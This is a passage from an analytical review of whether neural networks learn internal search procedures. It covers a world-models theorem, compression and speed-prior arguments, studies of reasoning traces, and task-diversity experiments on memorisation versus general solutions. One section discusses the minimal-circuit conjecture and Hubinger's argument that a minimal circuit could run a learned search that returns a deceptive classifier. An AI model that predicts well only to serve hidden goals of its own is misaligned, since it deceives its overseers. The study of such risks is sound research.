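The bits model counts instances whether or not the network has encountered them before. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis argued that there is direct pressure toward generality when failure on unfamiliar problems is fatal. Ruthenis added that AI developers already create something similar, because they don't usually repeat training examples. The pressure would be stronger on an agent that had to succeed in whole environments it had never seen, and Ruthenis suspected that human intelligence arose this way. johnswentworth agreed that the post had missed this and called it a very good and important point.

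The point is stronger for evolution than for training. An animal that fails at one unfamiliar problem may die, however well it does everything else, whereas a network that gets a question wrong receives only a small penalty. Training usually minimises the average error, so a type of question that makes up one in a million of the examples can contribute at most about a millionth of the total. This puts almost no pressure on the network to develop resource-intensive machinery for such a question, and networks tend to learn frequent patterns first anyway. The bits model doesn't capture this because it assumes that training maximises the *minimum* level of performance, which gives the rarest instance as much weight as the most common.

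That reply works for any single rare question, but rare questions can together make up much of the training data. If the data consists of a million types of question that each appear once in a million examples, every type is rare, and a network that didn't learn to answer rare questions would fail at everything. The important quantity is therefore the share of total error that comes from questions no common rule handles. Developers can raise that share by making the questions harder as the model improves, as RLVE does.

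A question can also be new without needing a new method. Most unseen trips were like this for the Manhattan model trained on shortest paths. If examples never repeat, memorising answers is useless, but heuristics that carry over to similar examples still work. Ruthenis's argument depends on questions for which even those heuristics give the wrong answer.

AI systems now do very well on questions that nobody had answered before. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months, and that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 with internal Claude models. Nobody could have stored the answers in advance, but the results don't show what happens inside a forward pass. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each of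 OpenAI's results on 372 open problems took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, so the model could have done a lot of searching in its written reasoning. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of these problems.

### What a competent agent must know about its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what must be true of any agent that can achieve many different goals. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent always has at least two actions, and that each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a chain of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such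 chains. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest chain.

The agent takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action, without any randomness. It doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can work out how its environment behaves. If an action leads from one state to another with probability p, the estimate of p will be wrong by at most

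√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if a transition happens half the time and an agent with a 10% failure rate is competent at goals of depth 51, the error is at most about 0.105. At depth 201, the limit falls to about 0.053. Agents that can pursue longer goals must make choices that reflect the environment more accurately.

The proof works a bit like offering someone a series of bets. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on 30% of tries. The robot can aim for the door to open at most r times in 100 tries, or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. When r is 10, a competent robot chooses "more than 10", and when r is 60 it chooses "at most 60". A perfect robot switches when r reaches 30, which reveals the door's 30% chance of opening. A less competent robot may switch a little early or late, which causes the error in the estimate.

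The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to the given depth, but the proof uses only n of these either-or goals. The method also worked in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, where all the agents broke this assumption by failing completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that see only part of their environment. For agents that act partly at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate.

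The theorem doesn't show that such agents search. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the transition probabilities, and they say explicitly that their proof shows the agent's choices encode such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An impossibly large table that listed the best action for every situation and every goal would satisfy the theorem, and the same queries would extract the same probabilities from it, but it would only look up entries. The random-walk model of Manhattan is a less extreme case, with an accurate street map but a policy of steering by compass bearing.

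The theorem implies that if a bundle of heuristics is good at long chains of goals, the heuristics must together contain the information in an accurate model of the world, however scattered it is. This helps the case for search somewhat, because a network that searches over an explicit model needs that same information plus a planning procedure. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model is enough, in principle, to work out good policies for any well-defined goal. The Compression section discusses whether search also has a shorter description.

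The theorem applies less well to systems that only answer questions. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent only needs to bring about the right state immediately after its first action, its choices may contain no information about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal. A model that gives one answer and stops is closer to this short-sighted agent than to the robot at the door, while a model that carries out a task over hundreds of steps fits the main theorem better. Even then, Cifuentes removes only the requirement that the agent see everything. The environment must still be finite, and every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out any mistake the agent can't undo.

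## Compression: whether search is the shorter procedure

A network with room for enough heuristics can do without search, so the case for search then depends on whether it is shorter to write down than the heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with a maze. Suppose the way through passes 50 junctions, each with a choice of left or right. A stored route takes one bit per junction, or 50 bits. If a program that solves any maze takes 2,000 bits, the stored route is much shorter for one maze, but each further maze needs another 50-bit route, while the solver stays the same length. The two are equal at 40 mazes, and beyond that the solver is shorter.

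One very long maze would have the same effect. If it had more than 2,000 junctions, the general solver would be shorter than the maze's solution. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that training on a single maze might produce a network that can solve all mazes, if the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough. They expected compression to help most with tasks like chess, where the details vary but one strategy works throughout, and not at all with randomly assigned labels.

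### What the simple count omits

The example compares search only with memorised routes, but a third procedure may be shorter than both. If all the walls of a maze are connected, anyone who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually pass through every corridor. The rule is to take the leftmost opening at each junction and turn round at dead ends. If this rule takes 100 bits, it is shorter than the stored routes from the third maze onward, and always shorter than the 2,000-bit solver. The walk includes dead ends, but deleting every stretch that the walker covered in both directions leaves the direct route.

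Following one wall through a maze doesn't involve comparing routes, so it is a direct algorithm rather than a search. It can fail when some walls are detached, because the walker may circle one of them forever, while a search also works in those mazes. But if all the training mazes have connected walls, compression favors wall-following. The premise that search is the shorter procedure therefore requires training questions that have no short direct method.

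The 2,000 bits also cover only the solver. A maze-solver can read the walls from its input, but most questions don't describe their domain so completely. A commenter on the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' paper pointed out that search generalises well only if the system can accurately identify its options, predict what each would lead to, and judge how good that would be. If a model of the domain takes 10,000 bits, search takes 12,000 in total, which is shorter than storing 50-bit answers only if there are more than 240 of them. The rule for evaluating outcomes can be long too. Checkmate is easy to define, but a chess program that can't look ahead to the end of the game also needs a way to judge unfinished positions.

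Heuristics may need much of the same knowledge, though. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that anyone can recover an approximate model of the environment from the choices of an agent that is competent at many long goals. Suppose the shortest description of that model takes 10,000 bits and the recovery procedure takes 500. The agent's policy then takes at least 9,500 bits to describe, because the policy and the procedure together would describe the model. A search with the model and a 2,000-bit planner takes 12,000 bits. So a bundle of heuristics that competent could be at most 2,500 bits shorter than search, and an untidy one could be far longer. This is good support for Compression, at least for the agents with long goals that the theorem covers.

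Length also depends on the language of the description. A programmer writes a loop once and the computer runs it as often as necessary. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so if a step has to happen 30 times within one forward pass, the weights have to contain it 30 times. If the loop accounts for 1,500 of the solver's 2,000 bits, the unrolled version takes 45,500 bits, and it is shorter than stored routes only beyond 910 mazes. (Some methods need fewer rounds, such as merging short stretches of path into longer ones in parallel.)

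### The objection from computation

Ivan Vendrov's main objection was that description length ignores running time. Bogosort, for example, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it can take impractically long because it shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Vendrov suspected that people expect networks to search partly because human programmers prefer short programs, since programmers' time usually costs more than the computer's. With unlimited computation, the shortest program for a problem is usually some kind of search.

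Vendrov described training as tuning a computation with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The aim is the best approximate answer within those limits, and the network gains nothing by finishing early. Any computation it uses to compare plans is unavailable for a better direct policy. Vendrov doubted that training favors short descriptions nearly enough to make up for this loss, if it favors them at all.

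For example, suppose one network spends its whole computation budget on a direct policy and answers 80% of questions correctly. Another spends half its budget on proposing five answers, which include the right one 95% of the time, and the other half on checking them. If the check picks out the right answer 90% of the time when it is among the five, the second network scores about 86% and beats the direct policy. If the check succeeds only 80% of the time, the network scores 76% and does worse. The objection therefore still allows for search wherever checking is reliable and takes little computation, but the outcome depends on accuracy for a given amount of computation and hardly at all on the length of the procedure.

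Hubinger and colleagues largely anticipated this. They noted that a network has to finish computing by the time it produces its output, which implicitly penalizes running time and so favors heuristics. They also pointed out that limited size favors search, because training has to get as much performance as possible from the available weights. The result depends on which limit the network reaches first. At one bit per weight, a billion weights could store routes for 20 million mazes, so a large network would probably run out of sequential steps before it ran out of room for routes. It is much less clear which limit would come first for the full range of questions that people ask.

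They also described a pressure toward compression that acts on brains but not on ordinary networks. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, so the design has to be compact. Training sets each of a network's weights directly. Human planning is therefore weaker evidence about what networks will learn.

### What became of the minimal-circuit conjecture

Hubinger and colleagues turned their point about running time into a conjecture about boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

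Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, had asked the narrower question of whether the smallest circuit for a problem could be a "daemon", a system that predicts well only because this serves some goal of its own. Christiano suspected that it couldn't, because a daemon has to work out that it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and simply predict.

Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, soon gave reasons to doubt this in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). A circuit might have to classify images, with each question supplying its own set of labelled examples. It could store a classifier for every possible set, but it would then grow with the number of sets, while a procedure that learns from the examples stays the same size. With enough sets, the smallest circuit would run such a procedure, which is itself a search over classifiers. The classifier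 it finds need not be small or fast, even though the circuit as a whole is minimal. If the procedure returns a deceptive classifier for even one set, the minimal circuit behaves deceptively on that set.

The argument assumes that learning is the most efficient way to handle such a range of tasks. A commenter on Hubinger's post asked why the circuit wouldn't just contain the right policies and choose between them with a series of if-statements. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, and said it would be surprising if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a lookup table wouldn't work for unlimited inputs, but still expected very good heuristics to be faster than learning. Another reader noticed that the formal proof never uses the assumption that the original circuit searches. It proves that a question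 about minimal circuits for sets of tasks is equivalent to one about single tasks.

Later discussions didn't settle the conjecture. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) doesn't fully accept Hubinger's proof. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* finds strong reasons to think that penalties on length and on running time would both select systems that learn internally, if the models are large enough and the tasks varied enough.

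The conjecture also combines penalties on depth and on the number of gates, which probably have different effects. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger argues that a strong enough penalty on depth or time just produces a lookup table, whereas the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. A simple table with a million entries is only about 20 selections deep but contains about a million selections. A penalty on depth therefore favors tables over search, while a penalty on the number of gates favors compression.

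Hubinger gives an example of how a penalty on running time could hurt generalisation. Suppose a model has to predict balls bouncing in a box, and in training each ball hits only its neighbours. The shortest program has one rule for collisions between any two balls. A faster program checks only neighbouring pairs, and it fails once the balls start to mix. Actual training minimises neither size nor depth, because the developer fixes both in advance, so even a proof of the conjecture would have little bearing on trained networks.

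### How search could be affordable

johnswentworth replied to the worry about wasted computation by arguing that a general search can also be efficient. The argument starts with where heuristics come from. Search needs them to avoid hopeless options, and if every kind of problem required its own stored set, a general search would save little. But there are general ways to generate heuristics. The best understood is problem relaxation, which ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easy version that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem.

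In a maze, the constraints are the walls. Without them, the shortest path to the finish would be a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate from anywhere. If one opening at a junction is 6 metres from the finish in a straight line and another is 9, the search tries the nearer one first. That opening may lead to a dead end, but A* still guarantees the shortest route because the straight line never overestimates the distance left to walk. The search can use this heuristic without storing anything about that particular maze.

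Relaxation adds some length to the search procedure, because the weights must also store knowledge of how to relax a problem. Leon Lang, commenting on johnswentworth's post, thought that "relax the problem" wasn't a clear instruction, because a system needs some idea of how problems break down before it can choose what to ignore.

johnswentworth argues that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal because constraints such as limited time and money are stable. This can favor search even in a single maze, if the destination changes. Suppose a maze has 100 junctions, each joining three corridors. Storing the right corridor at every junction takes about 160 bits per destination. A map of which junctions connect takes about 2,100 bits and works for every destination. Adding a 2,000-bit solver brings the total to about 4,100 bits, which is shorter than the stored directions once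 there are about 26 destinations.

Finally, recursion favors a retargetable search because the search has to run on its own subproblems. Ten routines with fixed destinations would take 20,000 bits, while a single routine that accepts any start and finish takes 2,000 and can call itself with new endpoints. johnswentworth also expected such a search to store solutions to recurring subproblems, which takes some extra bits but reduces computation.

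In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for generating heuristics is a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, even though it takes extra computation. For networks that run in a loop, Vendrov thought recursion was an even stronger argument.

Vendrov still maintained that the compression argument was wrong for the networks of the time. johnswentworth had argued that compact procedures leave more weights free to vary, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov replied that people should then be able to shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but its performance dropped dramatically beyond a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a factor of two is already a lot of freedom, and that this freedom might not correspond to individual weights that could be deleted. Much smaller models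 have since outperformed GPT-3, so the task didn't require 175 billion weights. That doesn't show that GPT-3 itself had learned a compact procedure, and whether training favors short descriptions is a separate question.

### What written reasoning changes

Vendrov's objection is strongest for a single forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a system that could save intermediate results would have more time to finish its computations, which would make search more likely. Written reasoning has this effect. The same weights run for every token, so they need to contain the loop only once, and the maze solver's length can fall from 45,500 bits back toward 2,000. The model can also take more steps on a hard maze than on an easy one. Those steps still cost money, but the limit on them is much higher than in a single forward pass.

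A model can take the extra steps in hidden states instead of words. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that reasons this way. On multiple-choice questions, it first spread its probability over several answers and then came to favour one. In 32% of cases it later backtracked, usually from the closest wrong answer to the right one, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong answers with implausible ones, the exploration phase became 54% shorter. The model seems to be comparing candidate answers, but the questions supplied those candidates, and finding them is a large part of the task on an open problem.

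Some of the work can also move from the text into the weights. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained models on written searches for CountDown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Models trained on shortened versions performed just as well, which the paper takes as evidence that they had internalised part of their thinking. But equal accuracy doesn't show whether they learned to search internally or learned heuristics that made the missing steps unnecessary.

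When the search is in the text, the weights still have to propose options and judge them. The search loop may be short and general, while the heuristics for proposing and judging take up most of the description. Go problems give some idea of how much these heuristics contribute. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the key move in local fights over whether a group of stones lives or dies. It compared the models with a blind search, with no learned guidance, and with KataGo, a Go program whose search relies on a trained network. Both programs had a budget of 200 simulations or positions per problem.

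On easy problems with no list of moves to choose from, the blind search was right 5% of the time, KataGo 49%, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 28% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%. On hard problems, KataGo scored 42% and Gemini 19%. Writing more didn't necessarily help. On the easy problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 14,600 tokens per problem and scored 17%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 2,800 and scored 16%. Bai and colleagues found that stronger models did better because they came up with the right move earlier and kept working on it. Coming up with it early depends on knowledge in the weights, so better heuristics probably explain part of the better search. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) had found that earlier reasoning models explored unsystematically, repeating themselves and taking invalid steps, and that their performance fell sharply as problems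 became more complex.

Heuristics can also judge the options. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board and converted the written reasoning of 14 of them into search trees. Models that searched more tended to win more. One model also won more at a higher reasoning setting with the same weights, so the extra reasoning helped. But among models that considered the same number of first moves, those that looked further ahead did no better.

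Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which move a model would choose from its search tree. They compared two ways of scoring a candidate move. One counted patterns, such as three in a row, only in the position right after the move, while the other passed values back from the deepest positions in the tree. The first predicted the choices better for every model they analysed, even though the models had written out the deeper positions.

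Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the reasoning and had three of the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in between 32% and 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in only 2.5% to 4.5% of turns, and putting back the deeper look-ahead made almost no further difference. So the models were comparing candidate moves in their text, but they chose between them by a shallow judgement. The study covers one board game and could analyse only models that show their full reasoning, so the strongest models may make better use of looking ahead.

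A heuristic may determine whether a model searches at all. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models trained on a mixture of straightforward solutions and solutions that backtrack. Opening with "Let" or "To" could switch a model from one style to the other on the same question, and the choice of style correlated with irrelevant wording rather than the problem's structure. By default, the models backtracked on factual questions, where it hurt their accuracy, and backtracked too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it would have helped.

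## Simplicity bias: what task-diversity experiments show

Even if search is the shortest procedure for a set of questions, this matters only if training tends to find short procedures. The usual reason to expect this is johnswentworth's counting argument that a compact procedure leaves more weights free to vary, so more settings of the weights compute it. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each either 0 or 1. If function A needs particular values for 20 of them, the other 80 can take any value, so 2^80 settings compute A. If function B needs particular values for 50, 2^50 settings compute it, about a billionth as many. Training starts from a random setting and moves in small steps, so when both functions fit the data, it should be far more likely to end up at A.

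johnswentworth called this the main explanation for why networks with far more weights than they need can generalise at all. It is less obvious that the functions with the most room in weight space are also the ones with the shortest descriptions.

### Short descriptions or small weights

Vladimir Nesov defended that link in a long forum exchange with Vendrov. He argued that training can favour simple behaviours without measuring their descriptions, because simple behaviours fill more of weight space, so a random starting point is more likely to lead to one. Vendrov replied with a counterexample, a network that multiplies its input by a single square matrix. Each matrix gives a different function, so no function fills more of weight space than another. Some matrices are simpler because they discard part of the input, but a random matrix almost certainly isn't one of them. Nesov had already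 allowed that his argument fails if every setting of the weights behaves differently. In real networks many settings behave alike, so the counterexample doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that the bias depends on how the network is built.

Vendrov's own explanation was weight decay, a part of standard training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This favours networks with a small weight norm, a measure of the total size of the weights. In an experiment Vendrov cited, weight decay slowly replaced memorised answers with a general algorithm. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a small norm and a short description might be roughly equivalent. Bushnaq's calculations suggested that a solution has more room around it when the network computes fewer and smaller independent features, which Bushnaq thought looked like a measure of complexity but wasn't sure was description length. Vendrov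 said a rough equivalence would be a crux.

A recent theorem supports Bushnaq's guess for one class of networks. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same layer in a loop and store each weight with fixed precision. Let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For functions with very long shortest programs, the smallest weight norm that can compute f approaches

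K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the norm is, for example, the sum of the squared weights, in units of the smallest square that the precision allows. The logarithm comes from the positions of the non-zero weights. Anyone who writes the network down has to say where each of these weights sits, which takes roughly log₂ K(f) bits per weight. If the formula held exactly at this size, a function with a million-bit program would need a norm of about 50,000, and one with a two-million-bit program about 96,000. A penalty on the norm is therefore close to a penalty on description length.

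However, the theorem describes the best possible weights and doesn't show whether training finds them. It also requires a loop, which an ordinary transformer has only when it writes out its reasoning. K(f) ignores running time, so the theorem doesn't answer Vendrov's objection about the computation budget.

The theorem doesn't support the counting argument either. Musat also studied extremely wide looped networks whose weights are all independent random numbers, and found that either almost none of them has a small norm or almost none ever produces an output. Musat describes this investigation as preliminary, and earlier work on networks without loops had more encouraging results. For now, the case that training favours short descriptions is stronger when it rests on weight decay than when it rests on volume.

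### How much volume explains

Researchers can test the counting argument by comparing trained networks with random networks that fit the same data. Peleg and Hein (2024) did this by guessing weights until a network got every training example right. These networks generalised worse than trained ones, but guessing is so slow that Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from physics on larger datasets and found that typical networks that fit the data often generalised as well as trained ones, or better.

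Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used small image classifiers whose weights could take only two values. Their algorithm moves through the possible weight settings, avoiding combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often, to estimate how many settings produce each combination, including very rare ones.

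With 30 images of handwritten digits, the typical setting that fit all the training data got 28.5% of new images right, compared with 58.7% for a network of the same design trained by gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also shrank on pictures of clothing, from 27.1 to 9.1 percentage points. In a deeper network, however, the gap on digits rose again between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data is scarce, and that the network's design matters more as data grows. So the counting argument is partly right, at least in small networks of this kind, but it leaves out part of what training does.

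Volume can also favour functions that are too simple. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) analyses a bias toward functions that are sparse or that change little when the weights move. In one limiting case, which the paper calls neural heat death, the bias outweighs the data and the network ends up outputting zero for every input, even if other functions have a much lower error.

### The diversity threshold

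Experiments on task diversity test the bias more directly because the network can learn either of two known solutions, one much longer than the other. They concern in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without changing its weights. Raventós and colleagues (2023) made the central result well known with a study of linear regression. A transformer receives a series of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, plus noise, and has to predict the next output. The training data contains a fixed number of different rules.

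With few rules, the transformer behaved as though it had memorised all of them and was working out which one applied. Above a critical number, it behaved as though it was fitting a new rule to the examples, which also works for rules it has never seen. This critical number is the diversity threshold. (Kirsch and colleagues had demonstrated a similar effect earlier, with scrambled images of digits.)

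To explain the threshold, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers in three settings, each with between 4 and 4,096 tasks (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025).

| Setting | What the model sees | Memorising solution | General solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Balls drawn from one of the training urns | Work out which stored urn it is and use its proportions | Count the balls of each type, adding one to every count |
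| Linear regression | Examples of one of the training rules | Weight the stored rules by how well they fit the examples | Ridge regression on the examples |
| Classification | Labelled items, then a noisy copy of one of them without its label | Recall the label from training | Copy the label of the most similar item in the input |

For example, suppose there are eight types of ball and 4 of the 12 balls drawn so far are red. The general solution puts the chance of another red ball at (4 + 1)/(12 + 8), or 25%. The memorising solution compares the 12 balls with every urn from training. If there were only four urns, a few balls would be enough to identify the right one, and the model could then use that urn's exact proportions.

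Ridge regression fits a linear rule while keeping its coefficients small. It has an exact formula,

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where w is the estimated rule, X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs, σ² is the amount of noise and I is the identity matrix.

The memorising solution almost always has a lower error on the training tasks, because it encodes those specific tasks. If the network ends up with the general solution anyway, lower training error can't be the reason. This makes the experiments good evidence about simplicity bias.

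### The trade-off between error and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a gradual weighing of evidence between the two solutions. They write the log-odds of the memorising solution over the general one as

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

When η is 0, the two solutions have equal weight. When η is 2, the memorising solution has about 88% of the weight, and when η is −2, it has about 12%. The formula predicts that the network's output will be the average of the two solutions' outputs, weighted in these proportions. The symbols have the following meanings.

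- N is the number of training steps, and D is the task diversity, meaning the number of urns, rules or labelled items in the training data.
- ΔL(D) is the general solution's average error on the training tasks minus the memorising solution's.
- α describes how quickly the returns to training diminish. If α is 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence.
- γ sets how much the evidence counts overall.
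- ΔK(D)^β is the complexity gap. It is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorising and general solutions.
- β sets how heavily the network penalises long descriptions.

There is no general way to compute the shortest possible description of a solution, so the researchers estimated it. They wrote each solution as a short program with any data it needed, such as the full list of urns, then ran four compression programs on it and took the smallest compressed size.

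The formula has three free parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to 80% of the combinations of N and D and tested the formula on the rest. They did this for 72 versions of the experiments, with 11 training runs in each. The formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on linear regression. Its average agreement with their predictions was 0.92 on classification, and its rank correlation with them was 0.97 on balls and urns. These are very good fits for three parameters, though the formula doesn't cover the earliest part of training. In three of the classification experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues also had to correct the formula manually by multiplying the estimated length of the general solution by five.

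The fit is evidence that something like description length affects training, but it also shows that the effect is weaker than a strict preference for short programs, in which each additional bit would halve a solution's probability. In a test without β, the penalty on complexity was far too strong. With β at 0.5, for example, the network would penalise a 10,000-bit solution as if it were 100 bits long. This partly supports Vendrov's doubts about the strength of the bias.

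More diversity favours the general solution because the memorising solution grows with each task it stores, while the general solution stays the same length. Other recent work finds the same pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new tasks rose during training when there were 10 training tasks and fell steadily when there were 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends the result to nonlinear rules. More diversity made a learner with fixed features better at new tasks but worse at the training tasks, while a learner that could learn its own features mainly got better at new tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that a diverse enough set of tasks can let a model handle tasks that had no chance of appearing in training.

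### When memorisation comes back

Early in training, N is small, so the complexity gap dominates and the general solution has the advantage. As N grows, the evidence accumulates in favour of whichever solution has the lower training error, which is nearly always the memorising one. A network can therefore learn the general solution and later lose it. Setting η to zero gives the step at which the two are equal:

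N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2. Suppose the complexity gap is 100 and γΔL(D) is 1, so N* is 10,000 steps. Doubling the gap to 200, with the other terms fixed, raises N* to 40,000. More diversity can also shrink ΔL(D), because a large set of training tasks starts to resemble the full range of possible tasks. Halving ΔL(D) would quadruple N* again.

Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that the time before memorisation returns grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. To see memorisation return with 256 and 512 urns, they extended training from 100,000 steps to 2 million and 10 million, with a learning rate that fell over time. The last crossovers they observed came later than the formula predicted.

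Raventós and colleagues claimed that, above the diversity threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues found that longer training brings the network closer to both solutions, but faster to the memorising one. On their account, a network that seems to be above the threshold may just not have trained long enough to memorise.

The formula is more encouraging for search. Memorisation returns only because it has a lower training error. If a maze solver already finds the right route through every training maze, storing the routes can't reduce the error, so ΔL(D) is zero and the solver should last however long training continues. But if the solver sometimes runs out of steps before it finds a route, storing routes would still reduce the error, and training could bring memorisation back.

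Wider networks memorised more in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments. As the feed-forward layers were widened, β fell exponentially and the boundary between the two solutions moved toward higher task diversity. This fits the forum commenter's prediction that a larger network might stop searching. Developers tend to increase network size and task diversity together, but these results suggest that the two have opposite effects on memorisation. The networks were tiny, however, and the experiments don't show whether large language models behave the same way with rare tasks.

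### Shorter or just faster to learn

Training may produce the general solution because it is quick to learn, not because it is short. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tested this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains and traced the circuits that made the predictions. Each chain moves between ten states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state.

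The general circuit predicts whatever usually followed earlier visits to the current state. The memorising circuit averages over the moves so far to identify the chain, then uses the probabilities it has stored for that chain. Networks memorised the chains when trained on fewer than about 94 of them, but learned the general circuit first when trained on more.

Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold as a race between a memorising circuit and a general one. The circuit that predicts better early on gains more influence over the output, and the other then receives weaker updates. To test this, they slowed the general circuit's learning without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving part of the network a label for the current chain, the threshold rose tenfold.

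The first of these interventions left the length of both solutions unchanged, so description length can't be the only thing that decides between them. Simple solutions may often be quick to learn, in which case the complexity gap in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could partly reflect how quickly each solution is learned. That would weaken the argument for search, because a search procedure could be short and still slow to learn.

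There also seems to be a second threshold, at roughly 7,000 chains. Below it, a network that has learned the general circuit eventually memorises the chains anyway. The time this takes grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so it should take about 100 times longer with 6,900 chains than with 6,000. Above the threshold, Gibson and colleagues expect the general circuit to stay indefinitely, because the network can no longer reliably store the chains. If so, the general solution lasts because memory is limited, which supports Coverage more than Simplicity bias. The threshold would presumably be higher for a larger network.

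### The general solutions are not searches

None of the general solutions in these experiments is a search. Ridge regression is a direct calculation, like the matrix inversion that Oliver Sourbut declined to call search. Counting balls, copying a label and looking up what followed last time don't involve solving subproblems or comparing possible answers. If anything, the memorising solution is closer to search, because it scores a list of stored candidates against the evidence. In these settings, more task diversity pushes the network away from the memorising solution and toward a fixed formula.

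The word "task" also means something narrower here than in the argument for search. Training a network on 4,096 urns means training it on 4,096 versions of one kind of question. The experiments show how training responds to many versions of the same problem, but not whether it would produce a single method for urns, routes and proofs.

Daniel Murfet, commenting on johnswentworth's post, asked whether some general principle of Bayesian statistics makes general-purpose search tend to beat other solutions. Under the formula, search wins only if it is short enough, and accurate enough on the training data, to beat both the memorising solution and every direct method. Testing that requires problems that have no short direct method.

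In a task closer to search, *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained transformers from scratch to plan multi-step routes through branching graphs. The models first learned the local heuristic of naming any neighbour of the starting point, which is right a quarter of the time when there are four branches. Some then switched abruptly to the full multi-step strategy. The others never found it and instead memorised the training graphs, so their error kept falling on those graphs but rose on new ones.

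## Harder questions, limited capacity and shortcut learning

The fourth premise, learnability, is that harder questions lead training to a search rather than a shortcut. The graph-planning transformers that ended up memorising show that this can fail. Whether it holds depends on which procedures training can reach, as well as on how accurate or short those procedures are.

### Reachability

Hubinger and colleagues used "reachability" to mean how hard it is for training to arrive at a particular procedure. Training moves in small steps, so to reach a search procedure it needs a path from the starting weights along which the score improves fairly steadily. If every procedure close to the search performs badly, training may never reach it, even if the search would score perfectly. They suspected that much of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it helped at all.

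Suppose a network in a maze can turn back at a dead end but keeps no record of where it has been. It will often walk back into the same dead end, so turning back helps little, and training is unlikely to strengthen the ability much. A rule such as "take the corridor that points toward the exit" helps as soon as it appears.

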